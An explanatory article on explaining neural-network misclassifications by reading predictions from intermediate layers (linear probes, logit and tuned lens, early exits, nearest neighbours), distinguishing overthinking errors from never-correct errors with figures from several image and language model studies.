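# Explaining misclassifications by comparing intermediate-layer predictions with the final output and the true label

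## How a class is read from an intermediate layer, and which kinds of error this separates

Comparing intermediate-layer predictions with the final output and the true label is a way to study the mistakes of neural network classifiers. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. If it labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the output doesn't show where in the network the error arose. The method therefore also reads a predicted class from intermediate layers. In some misclassified photographs of cats, an earlier layer predicts "cat" and later layers change the prediction, while in others no intermediate layer predicts "cat" at all.

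The methods for reading a class from an intermediate layer come from two older lines of work. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a small classifier to each layer of a trained network to measure how well that layer separates the classes. Engineers also attached classifiers to intermediate layers to save computing time, so that an easy input could leave the network before the last layer (an early exit). Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, used such classifiers to study the network's errors. In the image networks they tested, they found that an earlier classifier had predicted the correct class for up to half of the errors.

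### From the input to the final output

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list. These lists are called activations, and running an input through all the layers is called a forward pass.

In an image network the first list holds the pixel values, and the form of the later ones depends on the network's design. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the activations keep the layout of a picture. The fourth of its sixteen blocks outputs a 28 by 28 grid with 512 numbers at each position, and the last outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 at each. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and carries one vector (a list of fixed length) per patch through all its blocks, plus an extra vector, the class token, which is usually used for the final decision. Most current language models are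 also transformers, with one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word).

The last step is the final classifier. It multiplies the last activations by a matrix and so produces one score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_c$ into probabilities that sum to one,

$$\hat{p}_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{k}\exp(z_k)},$$

and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is also the one with the highest logit. Training adjusts the weights so that, over many labelled examples, the correct label gets a higher probability.

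Standard training directly optimizes only the final output. If the classes are also easy to tell apart in the middle of the network, that is a by-product, as Alain and Bengio point out. An intermediate layer therefore has no predicted class of its own, and a researcher needs a readout to get one. A readout is any procedure that turns the layer's activations into a class, which is called the intermediate prediction. Researchers use several readouts, which differ in ways that matter for explaining errors.

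### Readouts that use labelled examples

The plainest is the linear probe. Write $h_k$ for the activations after layer $k$. The probe computes

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

which has the same form as a network's own final classifier. Only the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are new. Alain and Bengio fit them separately for each layer, on training images and their true labels, and block the training signal at the probe so that it never reaches the network, whose weights stay frozen. The fitting problem is convex, so there are no false minima for the training to get stuck in. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first block, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last.

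A linear probe's error can fall from one layer to the next, even though a layer can only pass on or discard information about the image, because the probe detects only information that a weighted sum can extract. The pixels contain everything that distinguishes this cat from a dog, but not in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. So a wrong intermediate prediction shows only that this probe failed to extract the true class, and the layer may still contain the information needed to identify it.

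A probe on an early layer can be too large to be practical. The first layers of Inception v3, another image network, produce a few million numbers per image, so a single probe on all of them would take up gigabytes. Alain and Bengio used a fixed random subset of those numbers instead. For ResNet-50, they pooled each channel of the grid into one number.

Kaya and colleagues use a closely related internal classifier. It shrinks each channel to a grid of at most 4 by 4, using a learned mixture of average and maximum pooling, and then applies a single linear layer. They attach six of these classifiers, at the layers closest to 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% of the network's total computation. In one of two training modes, they freeze the original weights and train only the internal classifiers, for 25 passes through the training set, so the original network's final predictions stay the same, including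 its errors. The classifiers increase the size of VGG-16, a convolutional network, from 21.2 to 26.8 million parameters, and that of the much smaller MobileNet from 3.4 to 11.2 million.

The other mode trains the network and the internal classifiers together. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, minimise a weighted sum of losses with one term for each exit,

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\, L(\hat{\boldsymbol{y}}_{\text{exit}_n}, \boldsymbol{y}),$$

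so that the early layers now come under direct pressure to separate the classes. Kaya and colleagues start each internal classifier's weight in the sum at 0.01 and raise it steadily to that classifier's share of the computation. Both modes exist for language models as well. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) also lists a hybrid, BERxiT, whose training alternates between updating the network and updating the exits.

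The choice between the modes matters for explaining errors because joint training produces a different network. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) compared the frozen and joint regimes with a mixed one, which trains the network first and then everything together. On a ResNet-20, after matching corresponding neurons, they found that the loss stayed low along the straight line between the frozen regime's weights and the mixed regime's. The jointly trained weights lay in a separate basin of the loss.

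The choice of regime also affects accuracy. When a small vision transformer on ImageNet was limited to an average of a quarter of the full computation, accuracy was 10.2% in the frozen regime and 36.4% in the joint regime. At the full budget, the frozen regime was more accurate, with 71.6% against 68.4%. Joint training thus improves intermediate predictions but changes which inputs the network gets wrong. Explaining why an existing network misclassified a given image therefore requires keeping that network frozen.

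Reading a class from an intermediate layer with nearest neighbours requires no further training, adds no parameters and leaves the network unchanged. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) runs the training set through the trained network and stores every layer's activations with the labels. For a new input, it finds the $k$ stored activations closest to the input's own at each layer, and the most common label among these neighbours serves as the intermediate prediction. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) uses 30 neighbours and takes predictions from the raw input through to the final softmax. It reports that the accuracy of these predictions hardly depends on $k$ over a wide range. The main burden is storing and searching the activations, so the software in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*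 (2025) compresses them and searches only for approximate neighbours.

### Readouts that reuse the final classifier

The logit lens needs neither labels nor training. It applies the network's own final output layer to the activations of an earlier layer. This is possible in a transformer because each layer adds an update to a vector whose length never changes, $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the network's final logits, seen from layer $\ell$, as

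$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big] W_U,$$

where LayerNorm is a rescaling step and $W_U$ the output matrix. The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U.$$

The result is the output the network would give if all remaining layers contributed nothing. The method adds no parameters and does not change the network.

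The technique was introduced in 2020 for the language model GPT-2. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied it to images. They multiply the class-token and image-patch vectors from earlier blocks of a vision transformer by its final classifier, a matrix with one row per class. In every model they tested on ImageNet photographs, the share of images with at least one last-block patch vector that ranked the correct class first was higher than the model's accuracy. In some misclassified images, then, a patch vector still encodes the true class while the class token yields a wrong one. The readout therefore depends on the choice of token as well as the layer. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, read only the class token at each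 layer and record where the correct class first has the highest logit.

The logit lens relies on early and late layers encoding their contents in the same way, which they often do not. Belrose and colleagues found that in the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's outputs systematically favoured some words over others, with a divergence from the model's final output of around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input word in more than half the layers.

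Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned correction for each layer before the final classifier:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Each layer gets a new matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$, which are trained while the network stays frozen. Training doesn't use the true labels. It starts from a correction that changes nothing, then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the lens's output and the network's final output.

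The tuned lens is trained to match the network's final output, so on inputs that the network gets wrong, it learns to approximate the wrong answer. A linear probe is trained on the true labels and may classify some of these inputs correctly. The same misclassified input can therefore have a correct intermediate prediction under a probe but not under the tuned lens.

| Readout | New parameters | What they are fitted to | Network altered? |
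|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One matrix and one vector per layer | True labels | No |
| Internal classifier, frozen network | A small classifier at each chosen layer | True labels | No |
| Internal classifier, joint training | A small classifier at each chosen layer | True labels | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours | None, but stored activations with true labels | No fitting | No |
| Logit lens | None | No fitting | No |
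| Tuned lens | One matrix and one vector per layer | The network's final output | No |

Language models need one further step, restricting the prediction to the allowed answers, because their final classifier scores every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. For a multiple-choice question, the intermediate prediction is the option (A, B, C or D) whose token has the highest logit at that layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) similarly follows the probability of "yes" from layer to layer in models that answer questions about pictures.

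Comparisons among the answer options in the earliest layers deserve little weight. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tracked the options with the tuned lens and found that they usually reach the top of the vocabulary ranking within the first half of the network. Before then, comparing A, B, C and D means comparing options that all rank below other tokens.

### The notation and the error types

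Suppose a network has $N$ intermediate readouts. For one input, they predict the classes $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_N$, in order of depth. The network's final output is $\hat{y}_{final}$ and the true label is $y$. This notation comes from Kaya and colleagues. The sequence $(\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_N, \hat{y}_{final})$ is the prediction trajectory. Belrose and colleagues introduced that term for the full probability distributions, but here it refers only to the top classes.

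An input is misclassified when $\hat{y}_{final} \neq y$. If at least one intermediate prediction matched the true label, so that $\hat{y}_i = y \neq \hat{y}_{final}$ for some $i$, the misclassification is an overthinking error. Kaya and colleagues call this the "destructive effect" of overthinking. They also use "overthinking" for inputs that reach the right class early and end with it, where the later layers only waste computation. If no intermediate prediction matched the true label, the misclassification is a never-correct error. Every misclassification is exactly one of these two types.

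Cumulative accuracy is the share of inputs for which at least one intermediate prediction or the final output is correct. It equals the ordinary accuracy plus the share of inputs that are overthinking errors.

The split between never-correct and overthinking errors depends on the number of readouts. Adding a readout can turn a never-correct error into an overthinking error, but never the reverse. Counts from six readouts and from twenty-four are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same network.

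Each type of error has a narrower subtype. A late-switch error is an overthinking error in which the true class was still the prediction near the end of the network. A consistent early error is a never-correct error in which the final wrong class is already the prediction from an early layer onward. The researcher has to choose the cutoffs for "near the end" and "early". Some errors fit neither subtype. In an overthinking error, the true class may appear and drop out long before the end, and in a never-correct error, the prediction may keep changing from one wrong class to another.

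### Six invented images

The table below shows made-up trajectories from a network with six readouts and four classes. In this table, an overthinking error counts as a late-switch error if $\hat{y}_5$ or $\hat{y}_6$ is the true class. A never-correct error counts as a consistent early error if every readout from $\hat{y}_2$ onward predicts the final wrong class.

| Image | $y$ | $\hat{y}_1$ | $\hat{y}_2$ | $\hat{y}_3$ | $\hat{y}_4$ | $\hat{y}_5$ | $\hat{y}_6$ | $\hat{y}_{final}$ | Classification |
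|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | dog | dog | fox | cat | cat | cat | cat | No error (correct after a wrong start) |
| B | cat | fox | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | Overthinking error, late-switch |
| C | wolf | wolf | wolf | fox | fox | fox | fox | fox | Overthinking error, true class lost early |
| D | fox | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | Never-correct error, consistent early |
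| E | fox | cat | wolf | dog | cat | wolf | wolf | dog | Never-correct error, wandering |
| F | dog | wolf | wolf | dog | wolf | cat | wolf | wolf | Overthinking error, true class read once |

The final output is correct for one of the six images, so ordinary accuracy is 1/6. The true class appears somewhere in the layer-by-layer predictions for four of them, so cumulative accuracy is 4/6. The difference is the three overthinking errors, B, C and F, where an intermediate layer predicts the true class but the final output is wrong.

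B, C and F have little in common beyond the label. In B, the prediction was the true class for five readings and changed only at the last step, so the final part of the network is the obvious place to look for a cause. In C, the prediction switched to the wrong class between $\hat{y}_2$ and $\hat{y}_3$, and every later reading agreed with the wrong output. F is much more like E than like B, because both trajectories drift and F's happened to pass through "dog". With only four classes, a drifting trajectory will do this fairly often by chance.

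Image A shows why the true label is needed. Its predicted class changes twice and settles only at the fourth reading, yet the final output is correct. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026), a study of models that take in both pictures and text, reports that abrupt transitions between layers accompany both correct and incorrect answers. In the correct cases, the late layers appear to refine the answer rather than override it.

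Several studies describe trajectories without using the label, and their terms are easy to confuse with the error types. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the trajectories of TabPFN-3, a network that classifies rows of data tables, into five patterns across its 24 layers. In 72.2% of cases, called "early-stable", the final class appeared early and stayed. Another 5.8% were "late-switch", meaning that the final class arrived late, whether or not it was right. This category would include both image B and an image whose error the last layers corrected. Early-stable trajectories likewise include both correct predictions and consistent early errors such as D.

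The decision layer can also be found without the true label. It is the first layer whose predicted class stays the same for a set number of further layers. If that number is two, counting the final output as a layer, the decision layer is at the fourth readout for image A, the third for C and the first for D, while E and F have none. For B it is at the second readout, where the predicted class is correct, but the network later stops predicting that class.

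Two related measures, the prediction depth of Baldock and colleagues and the stabilization depth of Gong and colleagues, are stricter because they require every later reading to equal the final output. By that standard, B settles only at the final output, and nobody can compute either depth until the forward pass is over. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) uses a similar name for a property of a whole language model, the layer after which the average ranking of the answer options stays stable. In one Qwen model, this was layer 25. Because the ranking is averaged over many questions, the top option on a single question can still change after that layer.

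## How often misclassified images were classified correctly at an earlier layer

Kaya and colleagues made the first systematic count of misclassified images that an earlier layer had classified correctly. They trained four convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-56, MobileNet and a Wide ResNet) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which are collections of small photographs with 10, 100 and 200 classes. Each network had six internal classifiers.

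The full breakdown is for VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, with the trained network frozen. The network's final output was wrong for 4,135 of the 10,000 test images, or 41%. Overthinking errors occurred on 16% of all images (about 39% of the errors), and never-correct errors on 25% (about 61% of the errors).

VGG-16's cumulative accuracy was thus 75%, against an ordinary accuracy of 59%. Stopping the network earlier would not achieve this 75% in practice, because only the true label identifies which layer, if any, classifies a given image correctly. The best single internal classifier, the sixth, was right for 59.3% of images, barely more than the final output's 58.6%.

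### When the true class first appeared in VGG-16

The table below gives the point at which each image was first classified correctly. The loss rate, a derived figure, is the share of those images whose final output was wrong.

| Internal classifier (share of total computation) | First correct here, % of all images | First correct here but final output wrong, % of all images | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
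| 1 (15%) | 24 | 3 | 13% |
| 2 (30%) | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| 3 (45%) | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| 4 (60%) | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 (75%) | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 6 (90%) | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| All six | 71 | 16 | 23% |
| Final output only | 4 | – | – |

The network lost the true class for a little under a quarter of the images that an internal classifier had got right. The loss rates are rough because they were calculated from whole-number percentages. The 25% for the sixth classifier, for example, could be anything from 11% to 43%. Images that the first classifier got right had a lower loss rate than images first classified correctly at classifiers 2 to 5, even though they had the most layers left in which to go wrong. This difference is too large to be due to rounding.

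This is probably because these images are easier. In the examples Kaya and colleagues show, the photographs that the first classifier recognises are typical views of a Persian cat or a golden retriever. In those recognised only later, the animal may be partly hidden or small in the frame.

The first classifier was the only one to predict the true class for 46 images, about 15% of the roughly 300 that it got right and the final output got wrong. For most of the 300, at least one classifier between the first and the final output also predicted the true class.

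Gong and colleagues made a similar comparison in TabPFN-3, the network for data tables, starting from a single layer, the tenth of 24. Their "retain" rate is the share of correct predictions at that layer that are still correct at the end, so the loss rate is one minus the retain rate. Their "rescue" rate is the share of wrong predictions at that layer that are correct at the end. They sorted inputs by ambiguity, which they measured as the distance to the nearest example of another class relative to the distance to the nearest example of the same class.

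Later layers corrected wrong predictions less often for ambiguous inputs than for clear ones, and changed correct predictions to wrong ones more often. As a group, ambiguous inputs still gained more accuracy from the later layers, which is possible only because many more of them were wrong at the tenth layer.

### Overthinking errors on easier and harder datasets

Kaya and colleagues also report the gap between cumulative and ordinary accuracy for each dataset, which equals the share of images with overthinking errors. The gap was 4 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on Tiny ImageNet. These figures are presumably averages over the four networks, since VGG-16 alone had a gap of 16 points on Tiny ImageNet. If so, dividing each figure by the networks' average error rate on that dataset gives the share of errors that were overthinking errors.

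| Dataset | Classes | Average error rate of the four networks | Overthinking errors, % of all images | Overthinking errors, % of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 7.5% | 4 | about 53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 30.1% | 13 | about 43% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 42.0% | 14 | about 33% |

The paper's best-known claim, that overthinking accounts for "up to 50%" of misclassifications, fits the CIFAR-10 row, though the 4 points are rounded and the true share could lie between 47% and 60%. On Tiny ImageNet the average is closer to a third. The 50% is an upper figure and probably comes from the easiest of the three tasks, so quoting it without that context could mislead.

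It makes sense that the share of misclassified images that were classified correctly at an earlier layer is highest on CIFAR-10. At least one internal classifier was correct for 95% of CIFAR-10 images, against 69% on Tiny ImageNet. When nearly every image is classified correctly at some layer, many of the images with a wrong final prediction will have been too. Internal classifiers are also more likely to be correct by chance when there are only ten classes.

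Those test images were clean photographs. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022) studied networks with early exits on images degraded by common corruptions. Accuracy rose significantly when every image left at the first exit that classified it correctly. That accuracy is, by definition, the cumulative accuracy, so some degraded images are also classified correctly at an early exit and misclassified later.

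### Frozen ResNets on ImageNet

*When Do Models Actually Decide?* (CVPR, 2026) uses larger images and 1,000 classes. It tests frozen ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers, pretrained on ImageNet. Linear probes predict the class at twelve points, L0 to L11, from the output of the first convolution to the final average pooling. Each probe receives the average of each channel over the whole image. The paper trains the probes on 35,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and evaluates them on the other 15,000.

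The study looks for each image's decision layer, where the predicted class must stay the same at the next $k$ points, rather than counting images that were right at some point. Most results use $k=2$, so three consecutive predictions must agree. If an image never meets this requirement, the study assigns it to L11 by convention, so "L11" means "never stable". The study then measures the stable-but-wrong rate, which is how often the class at the decision layer is wrong.

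Grouped by decision layer, the results of *When Do Models Actually Decide?* for ResNet-50 look like this:

| Decision layer, $k=2$ | Share of all images | Wrong at the decision layer | Wrong, % of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 to L2 | 34.7% | 97.5% | 33.9 |
| L3 to L6 | 22.1% | 88.4% | 19.5 |
| L7 and L8 | 2.0% | 26% | 0.5 |
| L9 | 23.5% | 7.2% | 1.7 |
| Never stable (L11) | 17.6% | 23.5% | 4.1 |
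| All images | 100% | 59.7% | 59.7 |

The total error rate of 59.7% is the average of the error rates at each point, weighted by the number of images that settle there. ResNet-50's final output is wrong for only 23.9% of images, so at least 35.8% of all images had a wrong class at the decision layer and a correct one in the final output.

A stricter comparison uses the last probe as the end point, since the decision layer for never-stable images is the last probe itself. According to Papernotes' third-party summary of *When Do Models Actually Decide?* (2026), that probe was right for 73.7% of images and so wrong for 26.3%. On this comparison, the minimum share of all images in which later layers corrected a settled wrong prediction falls to 33%.

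So the early points produce many stable readings but hardly any correct ones. Most readings don't stay stable for long. On average, the predicted class changed at 6.6 of the 11 steps between neighbouring points in ResNet-50, at 7.6 steps in ResNet-18 and at 6.2 in ResNet-101. In half of ResNet-50's images, the true class first appeared at L9 or later.

The decision layer depends heavily on $k$. The table gives its mean on a scale from 0 to 11, with the share of never-stable images in brackets.

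| $k$ | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.12 (1.1%) | 2.86 (0.5%) | 2.64 (0.3%) |
| 2 | 7.40 (43.8%) | 5.51 (17.6%) | 5.60 (10.5%) |
| 3 | 9.24 (74.7%) | 7.84 (63.0%) | 8.02 (62.9%) |
| 4 | 10.00 (86.7%) | 9.10 (79.0%) | 9.02 (77.2%) |

At least for ResNet-50, the jump between $k=2$ and $k=3$ occurs because probe accuracy rises sharply only at L9. Papernotes reports 4.9% at L8 and 46.7% at L9. With $k=3$, predictions at four consecutive layers must agree, so the last possible run is L8 to L11. An image that the probes classify correctly only from L9 onward has just three matching predictions, so the stricter criterion assigns it to L11 as never stable, even though its prediction did settle.

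The mean of 9.10 at $k=4$ is therefore weak evidence that ResNet-50 settles on its predictions late, because 79% of the images in that average have the placeholder value of 11. The mean of 5.51 at $k=2$ is misleading for a different reason: few images settle near it, since one large group settles in the first few points and another settles at L9 or never becomes stable.

### How far these figures can be trusted

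Much of the early error may come from the probes rather than the networks. L8 lies after the thirteenth block of ResNet-50. Alain and Bengio's probe at the same place, also using one pooled number per channel, classified 49% of held-out images correctly, compared with 4.9% here.

The probes at earlier points performed close to chance. In *When Do Models Actually Decide?*, the average loss for ResNet-50 at L3, the end of the first stage, was 6.79. Giving all 1,000 classes equal probability would produce a loss of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.91$.

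One possible cause is the amount of training data, since 35,000 images are only 35 per class. Whatever the cause, better probes would probably find the true class at an earlier layer for many images, and the fraction reported as a "third of all images" would fall, so it reflects this set of probes more than ResNet-50 itself.

Agreement between the probes at the first two points, L0 and L1, is also much less informative than agreement across a whole stage of the network. L1 is the output of a pooling step directly after the first convolution, so it contains nearly the same information as L0.

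The published tables are also inconsistent. One table gives the first point at which an image's class is both stable and correct. Another, labelled "always wrong and fixed", is supposed to give the first stable point for images that no probe classifies correctly, so no image can belong in both.

Excluding L11, which includes images without a qualifying point, the percentages for ResNet-50 add up to 55% in the first table and 54% in the second, for a total of 109%. The total for ResNet-101 is 134%. Also, an image that is always misclassified must be misclassified at the last probe, and ResNet-50's last probe misclassifies only about 26% of images.

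The fault seems to be in the "always wrong" table, because the "earliest correct" table agrees with the stable-but-wrong rates where the two can be compared. At L0, for example, 18.08% of images settle and 2.3% of these are right. That is 0.42% of all images, close to the 0.41% in the "earliest correct" table. The "always wrong" table is unusable as a count of consistent early errors.

A smaller mismatch concerns the accuracy of stopping at the decision layer. If 59.7% of images are misclassified there, the accuracy should be 40.3%, but the measured accuracy for ResNet-50 was 34.7%. The gaps for the other two ResNets are similar or larger. The layer counts may include images used to train the probes, which would make the probes look more accurate than they are on new images and could explain part of the gap.

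Despite these problems, the "earliest correct" table gives a useful upper limit on one kind of overthinking error, in which the network predicts the true class at three successive points but then misclassifies the image. In ResNet-50, at most 7.5% of images can have this error, because only 7.5% had a correct three-point run beginning at L8 or earlier. A run beginning at L9 includes L11, the last point, so the image is classified correctly.

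At most 7.5 of the 26 percentage points of error at the last probe, or 29% of the errors, therefore come from images that had a sustained run of correct readings at earlier layers. The study does not count errors with only one or two correct readings, which would add to this share. The early probes are also weak, and better ones would find more early runs of the true class, which could raise the limit.

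### Vision transformers and ConvNeXt

Fewer figures are available for vision transformers. Papernotes gives them for one, ViT-B/16, and also covers ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. Both have twelve reading points, at depths matched to those in the ResNets. The last column below shows the difference between the two error rates, which is the minimum share of images that went from a wrong class at the decision layer to the correct class at the last probe.

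| Network | Wrong at the decision layer ($k=2$) | Wrong at the last probe | Never stable | Corrected later, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.2% | 35.2% | 43.8% | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | 59.7% | 26.3% | 17.6% | 33% |
| ResNet-101 | 62.0% | 24.8% | 10.5% | 37% |
| ViT-B/16 | 53.3% | 19.2% | 7% | 34% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 30.3% | 20.7% | 62% | 10% |

ViT-B/16 resembles the two deeper ResNets. Its mean decision layer was 4.98, and more than half of its images had a wrong class at the decision layer. Mild noise, blur and brightness changes shifted ResNet-50's mean decision layer by 0.71 points but ViT-B/16's by only 0.01.

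ConvNeXt-Tiny's low rate of 30.3% at the decision layer mostly reflects how that layer is defined. For 62% of its images, no three consecutive probes gave the same prediction, so the last probe, which is the most accurate, was used as the decision layer. The same applies in part to ResNet-18.

These figures describe corrections, so they don't measure how many of the transformer's misclassified images were classified correctly at an earlier layer. Vilas and colleagues compare different tokens in the last block rather than different layers, so their results don't measure this either.

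### Limits on late-switch and consistent early errors

All the counts so far either compare images classified correctly at some layer with images never classified correctly, or compare right with wrong predictions at one chosen layer. They don't separate late-switch errors from other overthinking errors, or consistent early errors from other never-correct errors. However, the results of Kaya and colleagues limit how common each type can be in VGG-16.

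At least one of the first six classifiers correctly classified 71% of the Tiny ImageNet images. The sixth, at 90% of the computation, correctly classified 59.3%, so 11.7% of all images were classified correctly by an earlier classifier but misclassified by the sixth.

At the final output, overthinking errors made up 16.4% of all images (75% minus 58.6%). Even if all of the 11.7% stayed wrong, the other 4.7% of all images must have been right at the sixth classifier and wrong at the final output.

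If "near the end" means the sixth classifier, late-switch errors were at least 11% of VGG-16's errors, within about a point because of rounding. They were at most 39%, the share of errors that were due to overthinking. Consistent early errors have only an upper limit, the 61% of errors in which the image was never classified correctly.

Accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.6% over the last tenth of VGG-16, so those layers made slightly more images wrong than they corrected. In the other networks, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose between the sixth classifier and the final output, from 50.1% to 53.9% in ResNet-56, from 54.6% to 60.3% in the Wide ResNet and from 58.3% to 59.3% in MobileNet. The last layers of these networks corrected more images than they made wrong, though they may have caused late-switch errors too.

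For the ImageNet ResNets, the number of times an image's prediction changes between layers limits how many errors could have been consistent from early on. If an image's final wrong class is predicted at every layer from L2 onward, its prediction can change at most twice. *When Do Models Actually Decide?* reports that fewer than 5% of all images had two or fewer changes, so at most roughly a fifth of ResNet-50's errors would be consistent from L2 onward. However, the early probes are close to guessing, so frequent changes are expected, and a better readout might well reveal more such errors.

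### Prediction depth

The prediction depth of Baldock and colleagues comes closer to separating consistent early errors from late-switch errors, because it marks the last change of class. It is low for consistent early errors and high for late-switch errors, whose class changes near the end. But a high depth alone doesn't identify a late-switch error, because other images can settle late too. Among the six invented images, E's predicted class changes repeatedly and settles just as late as B's.

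In ResNet-18, VGG-16 and a plain network with seven hidden layers, predictions with a low prediction depth were more often correct. This was measured on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two simpler image datasets. The result seems to contradict the ImageNet study, in which predictions that settled at the first points measured in the network were almost always wrong.

Much of the difference arises because prediction depth is the stricter measure. For at least a third of the images, ResNet-50's predicted class changed again after the decision layer, so those images can't have a low prediction depth.

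Prediction depth is also fairly reproducible, as it correlates between networks trained from different random starting points and between architectures. The correlation is stronger between ResNet-18 and VGG-16 than between VGG-16 and the plain network. Networks tend to learn images with a low prediction depth earlier in training. These images also have larger margins, meaning the top class leads the runner-up by more and changing the prediction takes a larger disturbance of the image. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between depth and the top class's lead was −0.70.

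Training can change how deep in a network the classes become separable. Baldock and colleagues trained one network with a loss that does not reward a wide margin, and its average margin was about five orders of magnitude smaller than with standard training. In that network, the nearest-neighbour readings separated the training classes only in the last layers. They caution that many other factors may have contributed, but the result suggests that the mix of early and late errors can differ between networks with the same architecture.

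To find out why some images are difficult, they trained 250 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a different random 90% of the images. Each image therefore had two average prediction depths, one over the networks trained on it and one over the networks that weren't. Each average could be low or high, which gives four extremes, and they examined the 100 images closest to each.

Easy images settle early in both situations and are nearly always right. The other three groups behave as follows:

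- Images that look like a different class settle early when new but late when they are in the training set. Birds in flight against a blue sky, which the networks take for aeroplanes, are an example. The nearest-neighbour readings give the wrong class from the start, and the networks mostly agree on it. These are consistent early errors.
- Images that are ambiguous unless the label is given, such as ostriches, settle late when new and early when they are in the training set. The early readings favour the true class with moderate confidence, and later ones switch to a wrong class. These are overthinking errors.
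- Images that are ambiguous either way settle late in both situations. Some are unclear photographs and others show rare kinds of bird. Early readings are unsure and mostly wrong, and for a sizeable part of the group the later layers arrive at the true class.

The contrast between earlier-layer predictions and the final output is sharpest for images that are ambiguous unless the label is given. For the 100 most extreme examples, the networks' final output was right 25% of the time, while the nearest-neighbour prediction at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. So in at least 73% of cases, the layer 4 prediction was correct but the final output was wrong.

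That is far above the loss rates in the VGG-16 table because these 100 images are extreme cases, picked from tens of thousands for how they behave across 250 networks. These cases show that the same network can make both kinds of error on the same dataset, misclassifying some images from the first intermediate prediction onward and classifying others correctly in the middle layers before getting them wrong at the output. They can't be used to estimate how common either kind is.

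## How many correct early readings chance and training randomness would produce

In VGG-16, overthinking errors made up 16 of the 41 percentage points of error on Tiny ImageNet. Whether that is a lot depends on how many correct early readings would occur by chance. With six readings per image, some will match the true class even if no layer has identified the image.

### Matches from guessing

Suppose that each of $m$ readings picks one of $K$ equally likely classes at random, independently of the others. One reading misses the true class with probability $1 - 1/K$, and all of them miss it with probability $(1-1/K)^m$. The chance of at least one match is therefore

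$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^m.$$

If each reading were an independent, uniformly random guess, the chance that at least one would be correct is about 3% for six readings and the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, 74% for six readings and five classes, and almost 100% for 24 readings and two classes.

Even when a dataset has 200 classes, a random choice among five may be the better model of chance. A network might confuse a Persian cat with a few other furry animals but hardly ever with a bridge. If the early layers narrow the choice to five candidates that include the true class, and each reading picks one of the five at random, the true class will appear in at least one reading for 74% of images. The early layers have then extracted real information about the image, but they have not identified the correct class, so later layers did not lose a correct answer.

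The assumption of independence errs in the opposite direction. Each layer starts from the previous layer's activations, so neighbouring readings often repeat each other. A simple way to include this is to let each reading copy the previous one with probability $r$ and otherwise guess afresh. The formula becomes

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\left(1 - \frac{1-r}{K}\right)^{m-1}.$$

| Classes and readings | Independent guesses ($r=0$) | Three in four copy the previous reading ($r=0.75$) | All identical ($r=1$) |
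|---|---|---|---|
| 200 classes, 6 readings | 3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5 classes, 6 readings | 74% | 38% | 20% |
| 2 classes, 24 readings | almost 100% | 98% | 50% |

The 38% in the middle row is close to the 39% of VGG-16's errors that were overthinking errors. The five classes and the copying rate are invented, so the match is not evidence about how VGG-16 works. But the example shows that a share this large can arise even when no layer has settled on the right answer.

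Real readings tend to agree with each other and with the final output, which this model still leaves out. That agreement lowers the share among misclassified inputs, to zero if every reading equals the final wrong class.

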